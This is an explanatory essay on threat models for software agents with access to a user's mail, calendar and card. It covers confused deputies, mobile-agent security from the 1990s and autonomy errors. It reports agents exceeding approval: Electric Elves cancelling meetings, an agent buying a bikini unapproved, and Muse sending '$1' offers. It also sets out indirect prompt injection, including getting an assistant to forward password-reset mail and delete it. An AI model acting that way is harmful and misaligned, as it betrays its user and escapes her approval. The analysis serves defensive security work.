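# Threat models for software agents that handle a user's messages, calendar and money

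## What is delegated to a software agent, and what does a threat model list?

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for a person. Programmers were already building such programs in the 1990s. Most agents in 2026 use a large language model, a system trained on a large amount of writing to continue a text. Ordinary software around the model turns some of its output into actions, such as answering mail, moving an appointment or paying a bill. The user is the person who delegates the authority to take these actions and in whose name the agent acts. The provider is the company or project that supplies and maintains the agent.

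People have long used the word "agent" to mean different things. After gathering 211 definitions from readers on Twitter, Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function that the model can call to act outside the conversation, such as sending an email. Willison left the user out on purpose, because one model can set the goal for another. OpenAI's press material, which Willison quoted the following month, did mention the user, describing a system that works independently "on behalf of the user". That phrase matters most for security, because the agent's power over other people's systems comes from the user.

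An assistant with modest powers might read and send email from its user's ordinary address, edit her calendar, and spend up to 500 dollars a month on her card. She might ask it to find an evening next week for dinner with two friends, book a table, and pay the deposit.

### The loop

The software around the model (programmers call it the harness, or scaffolding) sends the model her request along with a description of the available tools. The model replies by requesting a tool call, such as a search of next week's calendar. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model then reads everything so far and requests the next step, which might be to open the friends' latest mails, look up the restaurant, send a booking request or pay. The loop ends when the model requests no more tool calls or the harness reaches a limit. The earlier steps stay in the text and serve as short-term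 memory, as Willison points out.

*What is an agent?*, an introductory essay, divides an agent's tools into read tools, which observe the world (such as opening a mail), and write tools, which change it (such as paying a deposit). The model decides each write based on what the reads have returned, and in this example one of those reads is a mail that somebody else wrote. The user's request and her friend's mail reach the model as parts of one text, so a stranger's message can act as an instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection.

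The model never touches the mail server itself. The harness does that, with credentials that the user granted when she set the assistant up.

### Delegated authority

Delegated authority is the set of actions that other systems will accept from the agent because the user has authorised it. That set depends on the mail server, the calendar service and the card company, and only loosely on what the user intended. For example, a user may want the agent to send a note to two friends, but if she gives it permission to send mail, her mail server will let it send any message to anyone.

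*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues from January 2020, distinguishes two ways a service can record such a grant, impersonation and delegation. Both use tokens, which are pieces of data that a program presents to a service as evidence of its rights. Under impersonation, the token identifies only the user, and the service cannot tell the agent from her. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token can include both, so someone reading a log can later tell which of them acted. Either arrangement can grant less than the user's full rights.

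The difference helps whoever investigates afterwards. It helps the restaurant less, because the restaurant sees an email from the user's address in both cases and will hold her to the booking. The agent cannot be held accountable for the booking either. Willison considers accountability the one feature that remains unique to human staff. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes linking each agent to a specific user identity so that somebody remains accountable for its actions.

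### What a threat model lists

A threat model lists the assets to protect, who might attack them, the entry points an attacker could use and the assumptions behind the analysis. The dinner assistant's assets include the mailbox, the calendar and the 500 dollars. Its entry points are the places where someone other than the user can affect what it reads or does, such as an incoming email, a calendar invitation or the restaurant's web page.

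A useful description of an adversary covers what he controls, what he knows and what he wants. *Lost and Found*, a 2025 Black Hat slide deck on account recovery, describes adversaries this way. One controls a user's recovery channel and wants to take over her account. Another knows which channel she uses but has no access to it, so he can only try to spam her or lock her out. If that channel is email and an agent reads her mailbox, this weaker adversary may be able to do more. He still cannot log in, but the agent can act for her and will read whatever he sends to her address.

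*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave the usual list of harms: the unauthorised release of information, its modification, and the denial of its use. All three apply to an assistant, which can leak a letter, alter an appointment or delete mail the user is waiting for. Payments and promises fit the list less well. An email that accepts a contract does change some stored information, but the harm comes from what other people are now entitled to expect of the user.

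The assumptions are the easiest part of a threat model to skip. A threat model for the assistant might rest on the assumptions that the mail company is honest, that nobody has stolen the user's phone, and that the provider supplies the agent it advertises. Each one leaves out a danger. Some assumptions are unavoidable because security is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a negative requirement. To prove that no unauthorised use can occur, a designer would have to show that he had anticipated every possible threat. They add that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. For a mail assistant, the equivalent is a colleague, relative or shop entitled to write to the user.

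A threat in this sense differs from plain error because an adversary causes it deliberately. Suppose the assistant misreads one mail in a thousand. If nobody is trying to exploit the fault, the misreadings will happen at random and most will be trivial. An adversary who finds wording that triggers the fault can use it every time and choose when. For this reason, Saltzer and Schroeder did not count features that only prevent mistakes as protection. Many batch systems of their day had plenty of these features but, in their judgement, no security.

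The US government now defines the security risks of agents more widely. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a public call for evidence, includes cases where nobody has tampered with the model but its behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. This wider definition suits an agent with a mailbox better, because if the agent sends a tax return to the wrong person, that person has it whether or not they schemed to get it. Errors and attacks still have to be measured separately, since a low error rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of a low attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal), and vice versa.

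### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, or in Saltzer and Schroeder's words "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They justified it primarily as a limit on the damage from accident or error, but it also helps against attacks. A companion rule, fail-safe defaults, has the system refuse everything that nobody has expressly allowed. This makes a designer's mistakes easier to notice, because users complain when a missing permission stops something from working. If the system instead allowed everything not expressly forbidden, a missing prohibition would go unnoticed until somebody misused it.

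To apply either rule, someone must be able to say in advance what the job requires. For a payroll program this is tedious but possible. It is much harder for an assistant that takes requests in ordinary language, because the dinner request needs the calendar, two mail threads and a payment, and tomorrow's request may need none of them. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. Their paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project they propose would begin with agents inside organisations, where control is easier, and might reach individuals' agents only in a later round.

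A program can do harm even with permissions that were reasonable to grant. Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using a story he called nearly true. About eleven years earlier, he had worked with Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare's staff wanted it to record language feature usage in a statistics file in the same directory, so they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

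The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file typed it in as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to that file, though the customer did not. When the compiler passed the name to the operating system, the system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

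Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler cannot refuse all output to other directories, because customers have good reasons to send it there. It cannot refuse output to SYSX, because someone with proper access to SYSX might want it there. A check for the billing file alone would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write.

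A confused deputy is a program whose legitimate authority can be used by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and permits its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but he could not direct it to the billing file because he had no capability for that file.

The mail assistant closely resembles the compiler because it holds the user's authority over her mailbox and takes in text from people who have no such authority. It is harder to secure in one respect, because any request in a stranger's mail arrives as loose prose, mixed with everything else the model is reading. The compiler received the customer's file name in a definite place, so a better design could attach the customer's rights to it.

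### Why mail is the most dangerous asset

The assistant's main assets differ a good deal in how much a misuse can cost:

| Asset | What the assistant can do | What misuse can cost | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Spend on the user's card | Unwanted purchases | 500 dollars a month |
| Calendar | Read, add, move and cancel entries | Missed meetings; a stranger learns where she will be | Often repairable, except for what has leaked |
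| Mail | Read, send and delete | Leaked letters, promises in her name, loss of other accounts | None that anyone can state |
| Stored credentials | Present them to each service | Whoever copies them can act without the agent | Until they expire or the service revokes them |

Money is the asset most people would worry about first, and the only one with a numerical limit on losses. Even if every payment went wrong for a year, the loss through the payment tool would be at most 6,000 dollars.

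Mail has no such limit, because other services use it to verify identity. When a person forgets a password, the typical website sends a link or a one-time code to the registered address and accepts whoever uses it as the account's owner. Li, Chen and colleagues examined 239 heavily visited websites in *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications* (2020). Of these, 92.5% relied on mail for password resets, and at 81.1% access to the mailbox alone was enough to take over a user's account. At the rest, an intruder would also have needed a username, which may well be in an old welcome message in the mailbox, or would have run into a system that blocks unusual logins.

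Those figures describe popular sites several years ago and exclude most online banks, because the researchers could not open accounts there. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, has since improved security less than one might hope. *The 2FA Illusion* (Wang, Arora and Reiter, 2025) cites a test in which Amft and colleagues simulated lockouts on 71 live accounts at sites that offer two-factor authentication. They regained 52.1% of the accounts using only access to the registered email address. Wang and colleagues explain that a site that uses emailed codes relies on the email company for part or all of its security. If a user connects an agent to her mailbox, that security also depends on the agent.

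*Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes how an attacker could use the assistant to take over a user's other accounts. He asks a website to reset the user's password, then gets the assistant to forward him the reset message and remove it from the inbox. He doesn't need her email password or her phone, and no message is left in the inbox to alert her. If the account is with a shop that has her card saved, the 500-dollar limit no longer protects her money either.

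The mailbox is also unusual in the threat model because it is at once an asset, an entry point for strangers' text, and a way out for whatever the agent has read. *Agentic Email* describes one cautious arrangement that closes the way out. The agent can read mail but has no internet connection, and it leaves draft replies in a plain text file for a person to review. This assistant could not have booked the dinner, and the essay concedes that it is far less capable.

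### Compromised, misdirected, badly designed

When an agent does harm, there are three places to look for the cause, and they call for different repairs.

An agent is compromised when an outsider directs its actions. For example, a stranger sends the user a calendar invitation whose description asks for the user's appointments for the month. The agent treats this text as an instruction and emails the appointments to the stranger.

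A misdirected agent follows an ambiguous or wrongful instruction. For example, a user writes "clear my Friday", meaning that she wants no new meetings that day. The agent cancels her existing meetings and sends apologies to everybody, including a firm that was about to interview her for a job. A filter for hostile mail would not have helped, because the instruction came from the user.

A badly designed agent can cause harm through its permissions or defaults, even without an attacker or a faulty instruction. Suppose the provider has set the agent to answer any question about free times by attaching the full calendar. A client asks in good faith whether the user is free on Tuesday afternoon. The agent sends the calendar, as designed, and the client learns that the user has an appointment at a cancer clinic.

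Real incidents often have more than one of these causes. At Tymshare, a customer steered the compiler, but he could do so only because the compiler had a licence to a whole directory when it needed just one file. Blocking that customer would not have removed the licence, so another customer could have done the same thing.

NIST instead groups threats by the state of the model. Its categories are attacks through hostile data, models with a deliberately planted backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal sets off), and uncompromised models that cause harm anyway. The last category includes much of what falls under misdirection. It also includes models that pursue an objective neither their user nor their provider intended, which don't fit comfortably under any of the three causes. The instruction to such a model may be clear and its permissions reasonable, with no outsider involved, so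 the threat model has to consider listing the agent itself as an adversary.

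## What did agent designers fear in the 1990s?

The idea that an agent might itself be an adversary is older than language models. In 1994 David Bennahum wrote in The Economist that an agent "looks disconcertingly like a computer virus" (quoted in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet). He was describing the agents of a company called General Magic, which travelled over a network and ran on other people's computers. Viruses did the same, so the owners of those computers had good reason to ask how they could tell an agent from a virus.

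### A program that travels to the shop

A mobile agent is a program that can stop in the middle of its work, move to another computer with its data, and continue there from the next instruction. Its appeal was that it reduced network traffic. To delete a user's old files on a distant machine, an ordinary program on a home computer has to ask for the list of files and then request each deletion separately. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) put the total at 2(n+1) messages for n files, or 202 messages for 100 files. A mobile agent crosses the network once and deletes the files there. This suited home computers that shared the household's telephone line and connected only occasionally, because the user could send the agent, hang up, and collect the results later.

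Telescript, General Magic's language for writing such agents, treats a network as a collection of places, each offering a service to the agents that enter it. In White's main example, a man named Chris has to fly to Boston. He gives a trip-planning program his dates, choice of airline and Visa card number. The program creates an agent, which travels to the airline's place, meets the airline's resident agent and books the flight. Before returning, it creates a second agent that waits at the airline's place until the day of the flight, then checks for delays once an hour.

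In another of White's examples, an agent orders a film and a pizza for a couple every Friday, charges both to the woman's card, and has reminders sent to two mailboxes. People now give similar errands to assistants built on language models.

### Authorities and permits

Telescript's designers controlled agents through authorities and permits. An agent's authority is the person or organisation it represents. Each agent's name combines its authority with an identity that distinguishes it from that authority's other agents, so a shop can tell whom it is dealing with and which program made the request. Agents can neither hide nor falsify their authority, and White wrote that "anonymity is precluded." A region, which is a group of places on computers run by one organisation, checks the authority of each agent arriving from outside and turns the agent away if the sending region cannot prove that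 authority. Shops can then bill the right person. White also expected the ban on anonymity to help against viruses, which depend on it.

A permit sets out what an agent may do. Some entries give the agent the right to use an instruction, such as the one that creates other agents. If an agent tries an instruction it has no right to use, the software running it blocks the attempt. Other entries set a maximum lifetime in seconds, a maximum size in bytes, and a maximum amount of computation, which General Magic called the allowance and measured in "teleclicks". If an agent tries to exceed one of these limits, the software destroys the agent.

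In a January 1994 message to RISKS, an online digest about computer hazards, Luis Valente of General Magic explained that permits protected users as well as the computers their agents visited. He wrote that an agent with a programming fault could "run away" and consume resources its user would have to pay for. Wexelblat (1994) forwarded the message to another mailing list in *More crypto in real life*.

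Three parties can each give an agent a permit: its own authority, the region and the place. The agent may do only what all three allow. For a right, that means all three must grant it. For a quantity, the smallest of the three numbers applies. In the following example the place's limit of 100 teleclicks is Valente's, and the other figures are hypothetical:

| | Own authority | Region | Place | What the agent may use |
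|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation (teleclicks) | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Lifetime (seconds) | 3,600 | 7,200 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Size (bytes) | 50,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Create other agents | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The agent's limit changes as it travels. If it moves to another place in the same region, and that place allows 600 teleclicks, the region's limit of 400 then applies.

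White's paper includes the code of a shopping agent that operates within such limits. It travels to a warehouse, waits for a product to fall to the price its client has named, and returns to report. Before it leaves, it restricts itself to 90% of its lifetime and computation, keeping 10% for the journey back. If it has 1,000 teleclicks, for example, it can use 900 for shopping. An agent that exceeds a limit it has set for itself only receives a notice, so it can still stop shopping and return.

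However, the code calculates the 90% from the permit the agent holds at home. In the place shown in the table, the agent would reach the local limit of 100 teleclicks, which is fatal, long before it reached its own limit of 900. A more careful program would reread its permit on arrival, which Telescript allowed, and reserve 10 of the 100 teleclicks.

Permits did little to ensure that an agent made good decisions. Chris's agent could book the wrong flight while staying well within its allowance. As a separate safeguard for his card, the airline's agent compared the name on the card with the authority of the agent presenting it. This would stop a stranger's agent from using the card at an honest airline, but it gave no protection if the airline's computer was dishonest.

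Valente's message did not reassure everyone. Wexelblat thought some of its statements were somewhat naive and asked Valente what encryption General Magic used. In a follow-up that Wexelblat (1994) passed on in *Valente clarifies on Telescript*, Valente said he was writing again because a number of readers had "strongly questioned" some of his claims.

### Who might harm whom

Goldschlag, Landwehr and Reed, in *Agent Safety and Security* (1996), sorted the dangers by who would suffer from them. The three worked at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. They discussed mobile agents alongside applets, which are programs that a user fetches from elsewhere to run on her own machine. Three years later Jansen and Karygiannis (1999), in *Mobile Agent Security*, wrote a longer catalogue for NIST, arranged by attacker and target. They called any computer system that runs agents a platform. The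 two schemes overlap but don't match:

| Who is in danger, and from what | Examples from Goldschlag and colleagues | Nearest category in Jansen and Karygiannis |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's computers, from a visiting agent | Impostor agents; theft or alteration of data; honest errors | Agent attacks platform |
| The agent and its user, from the computers it visits | Altered behaviour; a repeated purchase; a copied card number | Platform attacks agent |
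| The user, from a program she has imported | Damage to her data; disclosure to others; connections she never asked for | Agent attacks platform, if her own device is the platform |
| An agent, from another agent | No separate group | Agent attacks agent |

Jansen and Karygiannis also had a category for outsiders who attack the system, for example by intercepting an agent's order to buy something and sending it several times.

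The danger from imported programs most resembles the danger from a modern assistant, which a provider supplies and which runs with its user's rights. Goldschlag and colleagues thought it harder to deal with than the danger from visiting agents, although they listed the same defences for both. A computer can confine a visiting agent to a "safe box" with very few privileges without anyone minding. But a user may want an imported program to have her own privileges until it starts to abuse them, and Goldschlag and colleagues thought it impossible in general to detect when that happens. If the program had to ask her before every file access, they expected her to "mindlessly validate" most requests.

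Designers also noticed that permissions can be harmless separately but dangerous together. It may be proper for a program to read its user's private data and to open a connection to another machine, but quite wrong for it to send the data over that connection. A list of separate permissions, such as a Telescript permit, has no obvious place to record this restriction.

Jansen and Karygiannis used a model with only two components, agents and platforms. The user is represented mainly by her home platform, which, they noted, most agent systems assume to be honest and free of exploitable flaws. This model is reasonable for studying agents that move between platforms, but it leaves out much of what can happen to a user whose agent never leaves its home platform.

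Jansen and Karygiannis's guide is better on disputes and privacy. An agent might deny having made a deal, perhaps because of an honest misunderstanding, so both sides need records. Someone who sees only that a person's agent is talking to a travel agent can guess that her house will soon be empty. The guide also accepts that a shopper might reasonably want to browse under a pseudonym, as long as the platform can identify her if necessary. Telescript, by contrast, ruled out anonymity. NIST withdrew the guide in August 2018, saying that technology had become significantly more complex than the environment the guide covered.

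*Security for Mobile Agents* (1996), by Farmer, Guttman and Swarup of MITRE, a research corporation in Massachusetts, examined which protections were feasible. It described several as easy. A computer can verify who wrote an agent and who sent it, detect changes to its code, and refuse it access to files. Encryption can hide the agent from eavesdroppers while it travels between two cooperating machines.

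Agent designers thought it was impossible to provide most of what an agent would need from an untrusted computer. Nobody can guarantee that the computer will run the agent correctly, run it to the end, or send it on to the right address. The designers considered a few other problems difficult enough to need research but not impossible, such as how to test whether an agent is safe when it returns from running on other computers.

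### The hostile host

A host is a computer that an agent visits. Researchers worked extensively on protecting hosts from agents, but Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán, in *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems*, found that the problem of protecting agents from hosts was "largely ignored". Protecting agents is harder because the host runs the agent. An agent is a file of instructions and data, and the host must be able to read the instructions to carry them out. It can also read any secret the agent needs while it is there. Farmer and colleagues warned that "someone will peek" at a key or card number carried by an agent.

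Suppose a user sends an agent to buy a camera and gives it her card number. The shop's computer can copy the number and use it for other purchases. Goldschlag and colleagues saw two ways around this. The user could trust the shop as she would in person, where she hands over her card and assumes that nobody will keep an extra print of it. Or she could give the agent a signed message that authorises only this purchase. A thief would gain little by copying such a message, but the shop could present it again, with the signature still valid, and charge her for a second camera. None of the four systems Goldschlag and colleagues compared, which included Telescript and Java, defended against this kind of replay.

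To sign a fresh authorisation for each purchase, the agent would need the user's private key, which the host could then read. Goldschlag and colleagues said the fundamental unsolved problem was how a user could delegate authority to an agent without letting the host abuse it. Jansen and Karygiannis described a proposal to disguise the signing procedure mathematically so that a host could run it without learning the key. They thought the early results were promising but noted that the technique would not prevent replay.

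A host can also do harm by changing an agent's memory. Farmer and colleagues imagined an agent that compares fares from two competing airlines, visiting United first and then carrying the results to American. American's computer could raise the United fares in the agent's memory, or move the agent to the point in its program where it has already chosen to fly American.

In the other version, the first airline knows its rival is cheaper. Without altering the agent's code, it changes the number of seats the agent will request from two to 100. The agent then reserves 100 seats with the second airline, so the flight appears full and later customers have to buy from the first airline.

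Cryptography can prevent the change from two seats to 100, because the number should stay the same while the agent travels and the user can seal it before the agent leaves. Fares are harder to protect. The agent can encrypt each fare as it collects it, so that only the user can read it, but then the agent cannot compare fares while it travels. Farmer and colleagues concluded that an agent should make its important decisions on a neutral machine, such as the user's own or a travel agency's. They also expected the agent to make only a reservation, which the user would pay for separately while she was online.

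Jansen and Karygiannis proposed a similar arrangement, in which a "window shopping" agent visits shops and compares prices but has no authority to spend money or sign anything. A second agent, which stays at home, completes the sale. If a shop corrupts the travelling agent, the user may get a bad comparison, but the shop gains no power over her account. This is probably the soundest design in the literature of the period, and it needs no new mathematics.

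### Altered agents, copies and crowds

A host that alters an agent can also turn it against other people. In *A Security Model for Aglets* (1997), Karjoth, Lange and Oshima warned that a host could implant its own tasks in a visiting agent, which might then have to pay for the work. Farmer and colleagues described an agent that leaves a trusted machine, collects information about the programs running on an untrusted one, and brings it back. The agent carries both machines' addresses as data. If the untrusted machine swaps the addresses and restarts the agent, the author's signature on the code remains valid, but the agent will collect the information from the trusted machine and deliver it to the attacker.

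In *Things that Go Bump in the Net*, an IBM Research web page that Farmer and colleagues dated to 1995, David Chess gave a general rule for how far to trust an agent. An agent deserves only as much trust as the least trusted party that could have altered its program or internal state. If a bank's agent has just come from an unknown shop's computer, the next host should trust it no more than it would trust the shop.

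Chess also worried that agents able to create other agents might reproduce without end. If every agent made one copy of itself each minute, a single agent would have more than a million descendants after twenty minutes. Chess suggested charging for reproduction in some scarce currency or limiting the size of an agent's family tree. Similarly, a Telescript agent had to share its allowance of teleclicks with any agents it created, so creating more agents did not increase the total they could spend.

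That limit does not prevent what Chess called flash crowds, a term he took from a Larry Niven story in which cheap teleportation lets sightseers arrive instantly wherever something interesting has happened. Chess expected the same of agents with similar programs, which might all go to one server at once. If they also had similar plans for what to do when a server was busy, they would move on together and overload the next one. This could happen even if each agent belonged to a different user and kept within its permit. Gray, Kotz and colleagues (1998), in *D'Agents*, treated protecting a group of machines as a separate problem from protecting an individual machine.

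Chess's other characters were less alarming. A "freeloader" lives on services that a host provides free, and a "Flying Dutchman" does so forever, perhaps by copying itself to another host just before somebody terminates it. He thought hosts would tolerate a few of these, as shops tolerate people who come in to get out of the rain.

Almost all of these fears were forecasts. Chess called the newer threats somewhat speculative, and in *Looking for sources on agent security* (Chess, 1996), a request sent to two mailing lists that January, he complained of "lots of talk and little publication". Adoption was slow, and the magazine discussion *Trend Wars* invited supporters and opponents of mobile agents to explain why so few companies had deployed them. The lists of threats from the 1990s are therefore good evidence of what careful people could foresee, but not of how often any of it would happen.

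### Could a user trust a learning assistant?

Pattie Maes of MIT was interested in a different sort of agent and a different sort of trust. Her 1994 paper, *Agents that reduce work and information overload*, was about interface agents, which help a user with tasks on her computer. Software of the time required the user to start every task and monitor every event. According to the lecture notes in Brandeis University's *Agents*, Maes thought this would have to change if untrained people were to use computers effectively. Under what she called indirect management, the user and the agent would both start tasks.

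A Telescript agent followed a program that somebody had written for it. An interface agent, Maes explained, learned from its user and from other users' agents. The user therefore had to judge whether the agent had learned enough. "Agents will always make mistakes," Maes said in 1995, adding that anyone who delegates a task, to a person or a program, gives up some accuracy. She told Wired that year that users would accept agents more easily if the agents gained their trust gradually. Elon University reproduces all three of Maes's statements.

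This is sensible advice about errors. A user who has watched an agent sort her mail for six months knows a good deal about how it handles ordinary mail, but much less about how it would handle a message from someone trying to deceive it.

Maes's method of speeding up learning raises a similar problem. Her group found that agents were separately learning the same lessons, for example that mail from mailing lists matters less than personal mail, so they let the agents share what they knew. This saves time if all the contributors are honest, but by Chess's rule, an agent that learns from strangers' agents deserves no more trust than the least reliable of them.

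### Programs and data

*Back to the Future*, an essay from Spellbound Productions, argues that today's agents are less safe than those of 1994 because they lack permits and authorities. Its writers worked on Telescript, so they have an obvious interest in the comparison. AT&T shut down PersonaLink, the first Telescript network, so the design never faced attacks on the scale of the modern internet.

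The argument is right about agents that run out of control, since a fixed limit stops them whatever the cause. It is much weaker against a hostile message. When a calendar invitation gets an assistant to email the user's appointments to a stranger, the assistant reads one calendar and sends one email, both of which the user has allowed, and uses very little computation. Its authority is also genuine, so Telescript's checks on names, instructions and quantities would have found nothing wrong.

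The threat from a hostile host has also changed. A present-day assistant usually runs on a computer that its user or provider controls. It sends requests to the shop and receives text back, and the shop cannot directly access its memory. Designers in the 1990s would have considered this a great improvement, because they expected programs to be dangerous and text to be fairly safe.

Finin (1994), in *Re: security and intelligent agents across networks*, described two ways for agents to interact. More commonly, they exchange declarative messages, which the recipient reads. They can also travel or send procedures, which the recipient executes. The traditional advice against the second practice was "do not allow programs to execute on arrival", as Pan puts it in *Security Issues in Mobile Code Systems*, a set of slides on a later paper by Chess. Mobile agents made that advice impossible to follow,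 so designers tried to make execution safe. Jansen and Karygiannis suggested denying an agent any command that would execute an arbitrary piece of data as a program.

Everyone in this debate recognized that altered data could do harm. An attacker could, for example, change the number of seats an airline agent was to reserve from two to 100. This could make the agent reserve too many seats, but it could never make the agent search the customer's mail, because the program fixed in advance what that number could do. A designer could therefore list the items in an agent's memory, seal those that should stay constant, and write a test for the others. Farmer and colleagues proposed such a test, but Jansen and Karygiannis doubted that it would catch subtle changes, even in programs with a fixed list of variables.

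An assistant built on a language model has no such list, because any sentence in an email may lead the model to use any of the assistant's tools. Finin's declarative message can therefore have the same effect as a procedure. A designer cannot prevent this by removing the command that executes data, because no separate command exists.

Chess's rule still applies. The assistant's internal state includes the text the model has read so far, and anyone who can write to the user can add to that text. Under the rule, once the assistant has opened a stranger's email, other systems should trust it no more than they trust the stranger, even though it still has the user's authority to send mail and spend her money.

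## How can an agent harm its user when nobody attacks it?

An assistant can disrupt its user's meetings, lose their money or reveal their secrets even when nobody attacks it. Researchers at the University of Southern California learned this in 2000 by using assistants themselves. From June to December, they ran about a dozen agents called Electric Elves, each representing one person in an office. The agents rescheduled meetings, chose presenters for group meetings and tracked people's locations. DARPA, the US military research agency that funded the project, was pleased enough to ask for a version for its own staff.

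### Learning when to ask

An office assistant often has to choose between acting alone and asking its user first. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) call deciding when to hand over control arguably the fundamental problem in their field. The Electric Elves system first used decision trees to make this choice.

A decision tree is a sequence of questions in which each answer leads to another question or a decision. A tree for late arrivals might check whether the user is in the building, then how many people are waiting for him, and end at a five-minute delay. The researchers used a learning program to build two trees from the user's answers. Whenever a decision came up, the assistant recorded the circumstances, asked its user what he wanted done, and asked whether it should decide such cases alone in future. One tree picked the action, and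 the other determined whether the assistant should ask before taking it.

Users did not always reply, and a delay could leave a user's colleagues in a meeting room wondering where he was. The researchers therefore had the assistant act alone after five minutes without a reply.

Some of the assistants made embarrassing mistakes. One cancelled its user's meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised, applying a lesson from a few past cases to one that differed in an important way. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its five-minute time limit ran out. A third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. A fourth volunteered its user to give a presentation he did not want to give. It had also overgeneralised from too few examples, and it acted on what it had learned when its time limit ran out.

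The time limit is the strangest part of this design. An assistant asked its user only when the second tree classed a decision as one it should not make alone. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, the assistant made the decision alone anyway, having learned only that the user was busy.

The 50 delays are a different kind of mistake, because the assistant was applying its rule correctly. A five-minute delay is sensible when the user is five minutes away, but the tree didn't account for the earlier delays or the annoyance to everyone else, who had to keep rearranging their afternoon. Fifty five-minute delays add up to more than four hours, so one long postponement would have been kinder.

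The researchers then rebuilt the assistants to weigh the consequences of their actions explicitly. They used Markov decision processes, a mathematical method that assigns a probability and a penalty to each possible result of an action and looks for the course with the lowest expected total penalty. Because the method accounts for several steps ahead, it can favour one long delay over many short ones. An assistant also no longer has to choose once and for all between asking and acting. It can ask, wait, postpone the meeting to give the user more time, and act alone only when further silence would be too harmful.

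### The price of a question

For a single decision, the trade-off fits on one line. An agent should act alone only if

*p* × *C* < *I* + *W*

where *p* is the chance that the agent is wrong, *C* is what the error would cost, *I* is the cost of interrupting the user, and *W* is the cost of waiting for her answer. The left side is the expected loss from acting alone. The right side is the price of asking, on the assumption that the user will give the right answer. (How well users really answer such questions is a separate problem.)

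Here is the rule applied to two calendar changes and one payment, with hypothetical figures in dollars:

| Decision | *p* | *C* | *p* × *C* | *I* + *W* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a chat with a colleague by 15 minutes | 5% | 10 | 0.50 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Act |
| Cancel a meeting with the division director | 5% | 400 | 20 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Ask |
| Pay a $100 non-refundable deposit, with plenty of tables free | 4% | 100 | 4 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Ask |
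| Pay the same deposit for the last table, which others want | 4% | 100 | 4 | 2 + 10 = 12 | Act |

The two calendar changes are equally likely to be wrong, but an error in one would do more harm than an error in the other. The two deposits are for the same amount, but the harm from waiting differs. A fixed spending threshold, such as "ask about anything over 50 dollars", would treat both deposits the same way.

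Under this rule, a five-minute limit also suits some decisions but not others. The assistant can't justify cancelling the director's meeting on its own until the cost of waiting rises from $1 to more than $18, which might take a day. It didn't need to ask about the chat with the colleague at all.

Two things can go wrong even if the agent does the arithmetic correctly. A long series of actions that each risk little harm can pass the test one at a time and still do serious harm in total, as the 50 delays did. Also, *p* is only an estimate, usually the agent's own, and an assistant that has overgeneralised will underestimate its chance of error in exactly the cases where it should ask.

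Good estimates of *p* are hard to get. With the figures above, the assistant may cancel the director's meeting on its own only if *p* is below 3/400, or 0.75%. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without an error give 95% confidence that the true error rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. The assistant would therefore need to make about 400 decisions about meetings with the director, all of them correct, to show that it met the standard. If the user and the director meet monthly, that would take about 33 years. In practice, a designer has to use evidence from other meetings, which is how the overgeneralising began.

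### Approval rules with gaps

The users of Electric Elves were an office of researchers, several of whom had built the system. Personal agents reached the general public in 2026. Meta's Muse, launched that September, had more than 10 million downloads by mid-November. Many of these agents have an approval step, where the agent must wait for the user to confirm a proposed action, but several users found that their agent had acted without this confirmation.

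Annica Benning told the Wall Street Journal that an agent from a startup called Instinct bought her a bikini without her approval. She had returned a swimsuit and asked the agent to suggest alternatives from the same shop. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but she received an email confirming the purchase. She says this happened because Instinct asks for approval of credit card purchases, and this one used store credit.

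If she is right, the designers required approval for a particular means of payment when they should have required it for spending by any means. Her account is the only source for this. She also says that the agent works perfectly 90% of the time. Under the rule, an agent with a 10% error rate should ask whenever a mistake would cost more than 20 dollars, assuming that asking costs two dollars.

The same agent booked her a restaurant table, although she says it had information about her other plans that evening. The restaurant had a no-show fee of 50 dollars a person, which it agreed to waive. A booking can commit the user to pay, even though it feels less like a purchase than buying goods does.

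James Frakes, who sells vacant land through Facebook Marketplace, let his agent, Muse, nudge buyers without approval when a conversation went cold, but told it to flag any offer or negotiation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?*, another Wall Street Journal article, he woke one Monday to find that Muse had messaged "$1" to a dozen buyers for properties that typically cost between $20,000 and $100,000. Muse was allowed to send nudges, but a nudge that consists of a price looks very much like an offer, which it had been told to flag.

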